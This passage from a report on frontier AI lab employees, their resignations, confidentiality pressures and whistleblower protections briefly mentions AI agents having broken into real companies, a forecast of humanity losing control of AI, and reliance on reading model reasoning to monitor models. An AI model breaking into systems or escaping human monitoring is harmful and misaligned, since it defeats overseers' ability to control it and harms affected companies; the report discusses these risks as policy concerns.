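OpenAI had a similar episode earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. Whatever really happened in either episode, an employee who remembers both could reasonably conclude that talking to outside experts is risky.

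Korbak and colleagues made three recommendations. OpenAI should give outside auditors the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. It should not make its models harder to monitor, since safety staff rely partly on reading the reasoning that models write before they act. And it should state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. If it now publishes such rules and gives METR access again on the promised terms, the worst interpretation of the dismissals will become less plausible.

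### Jacob Coxon's resignation and testimony

Jacob Coxon, 27, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake.

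On 5 October he repeated his warning to the New York City Council. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports his view that humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in extinction. He said companies had kept the start-up habit of moving fast and fixing things later, which suits a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful. According to Stan, he also testified that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully.

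The claim about code is the most useful part of the testimony, because an auditor could test it. The forecast of extinction is an informed opinion rather than a finding. Coxon did not reveal a specific hidden offence, although newspapers called him a whistleblower. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared it would, since people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

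Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta told the council that they were focused on safety, but none could put a number on the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that catastrophe risks of 1%, 10% and 20% would be equally unacceptable. She said companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. No company has made an enforceable commitment to a standard nearly this strict.

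Coxon's resignation reached far more people than the petition did. His post had more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google left for independent safety research the same week, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). But a resignation can be effective only if people notice it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February with a public letter warning of interconnected crises (Business Today, 2026), and Congress did not respond in the same way. Coxon spoke soon after AI agents had broken into real companies, and his accusation was blunter.

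### What holds employees back

In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% of AI researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign over work on autonomous weapons. Several things make it hard to act on such intentions at a frontier AI company.

Confidentiality is the first obstacle to speaking up, because the people who know most about a danger usually learned about it through secret work. A warning is easy to dismiss unless it includes details, but disclosing them may break a contract or help a rival. Unclear rules make this worse. If employees can't tell which conversations with outside experts are allowed, their safest course is to have none, and the company loses advice it needed.

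Equity also gives employees a financial reason to stay silent. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He said this left him with nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still had equity in OpenAI. For most employees, unvested shares are a reason not to leave, and shares they already own are a reason not to alarm investors. Both effects grow with the company's value, and Anthropic is now a $1 trillion public company, according to Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. A public listing may eventually weaken the second effect by making the shares easier to sell.

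Careful employees may also stay because they expect less careful people to replace them. Suppose a researcher who stays would stop 10 risky shortcuts a year and her replacement would stop only 4. If she leaves, 6 more shortcuts go ahead each year. If resigning publicly might lead to a new rule that stops 20 shortcuts a year across the industry, leaving does more good on average only when the chance of getting that rule is above 30%. Most resignations probably have a lower chance than that. But this argument for staying may not hold if she keeps quiet to protect her position, because she might then stop no more shortcuts than her replacement would.

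Whole companies can reason similarly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. An employee who believes that the careful developer must stay ahead can see a request to slow down as a threat to safety. The belief may sometimes be correct, but it is also very convenient, since employees at every company can think of theirs as the careful one. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

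### Whistleblower protection in 2026

The main American law written for these employees is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Companies may not block these reports by contract or punish people for making them, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

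The protection depends on who speaks and to whom:

| What an employee does | Does the California act protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety researcher reports a specific catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| The same researcher tells a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate | Yes |
| The same researcher sends confidential details to an outside group such as METR | No |
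| A pretraining researcher reports the same danger | Probably not, unless managing such risks is part of the job |
| Anyone posts a general warning on social media | No |

The act would therefore have done little for Coxon, who worked on pretraining and warned the public about the whole industry. It also doesn't clearly cover outside contacts like those in the OpenAI dismissals. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or to people in charge. The 2024 letter had identified this gap, and the new act closes only part of it.

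European protection is broader in one respect. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered reports of breaches of its AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Britain's general whistleblowing law, which applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London, covers warnings of danger to health or safety.

The United States has no comparable national law for AI. In 2025, Senator Charles Grassley introduced a bill to protect employees who report AI dangers even when no law has been broken. In October 2026, however, the Associated Press still described Congress as inactive on AI. Federal rules on securities fraud offer some help to employees at public companies, for example if a company misleads investors about a serious safety problem.

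New York City's council is considering giving whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, has invited current and former employees to come forward publicly or in confidence. A reward could make up for some lost equity, but only if a company has broken a law and a regulator can prove it.
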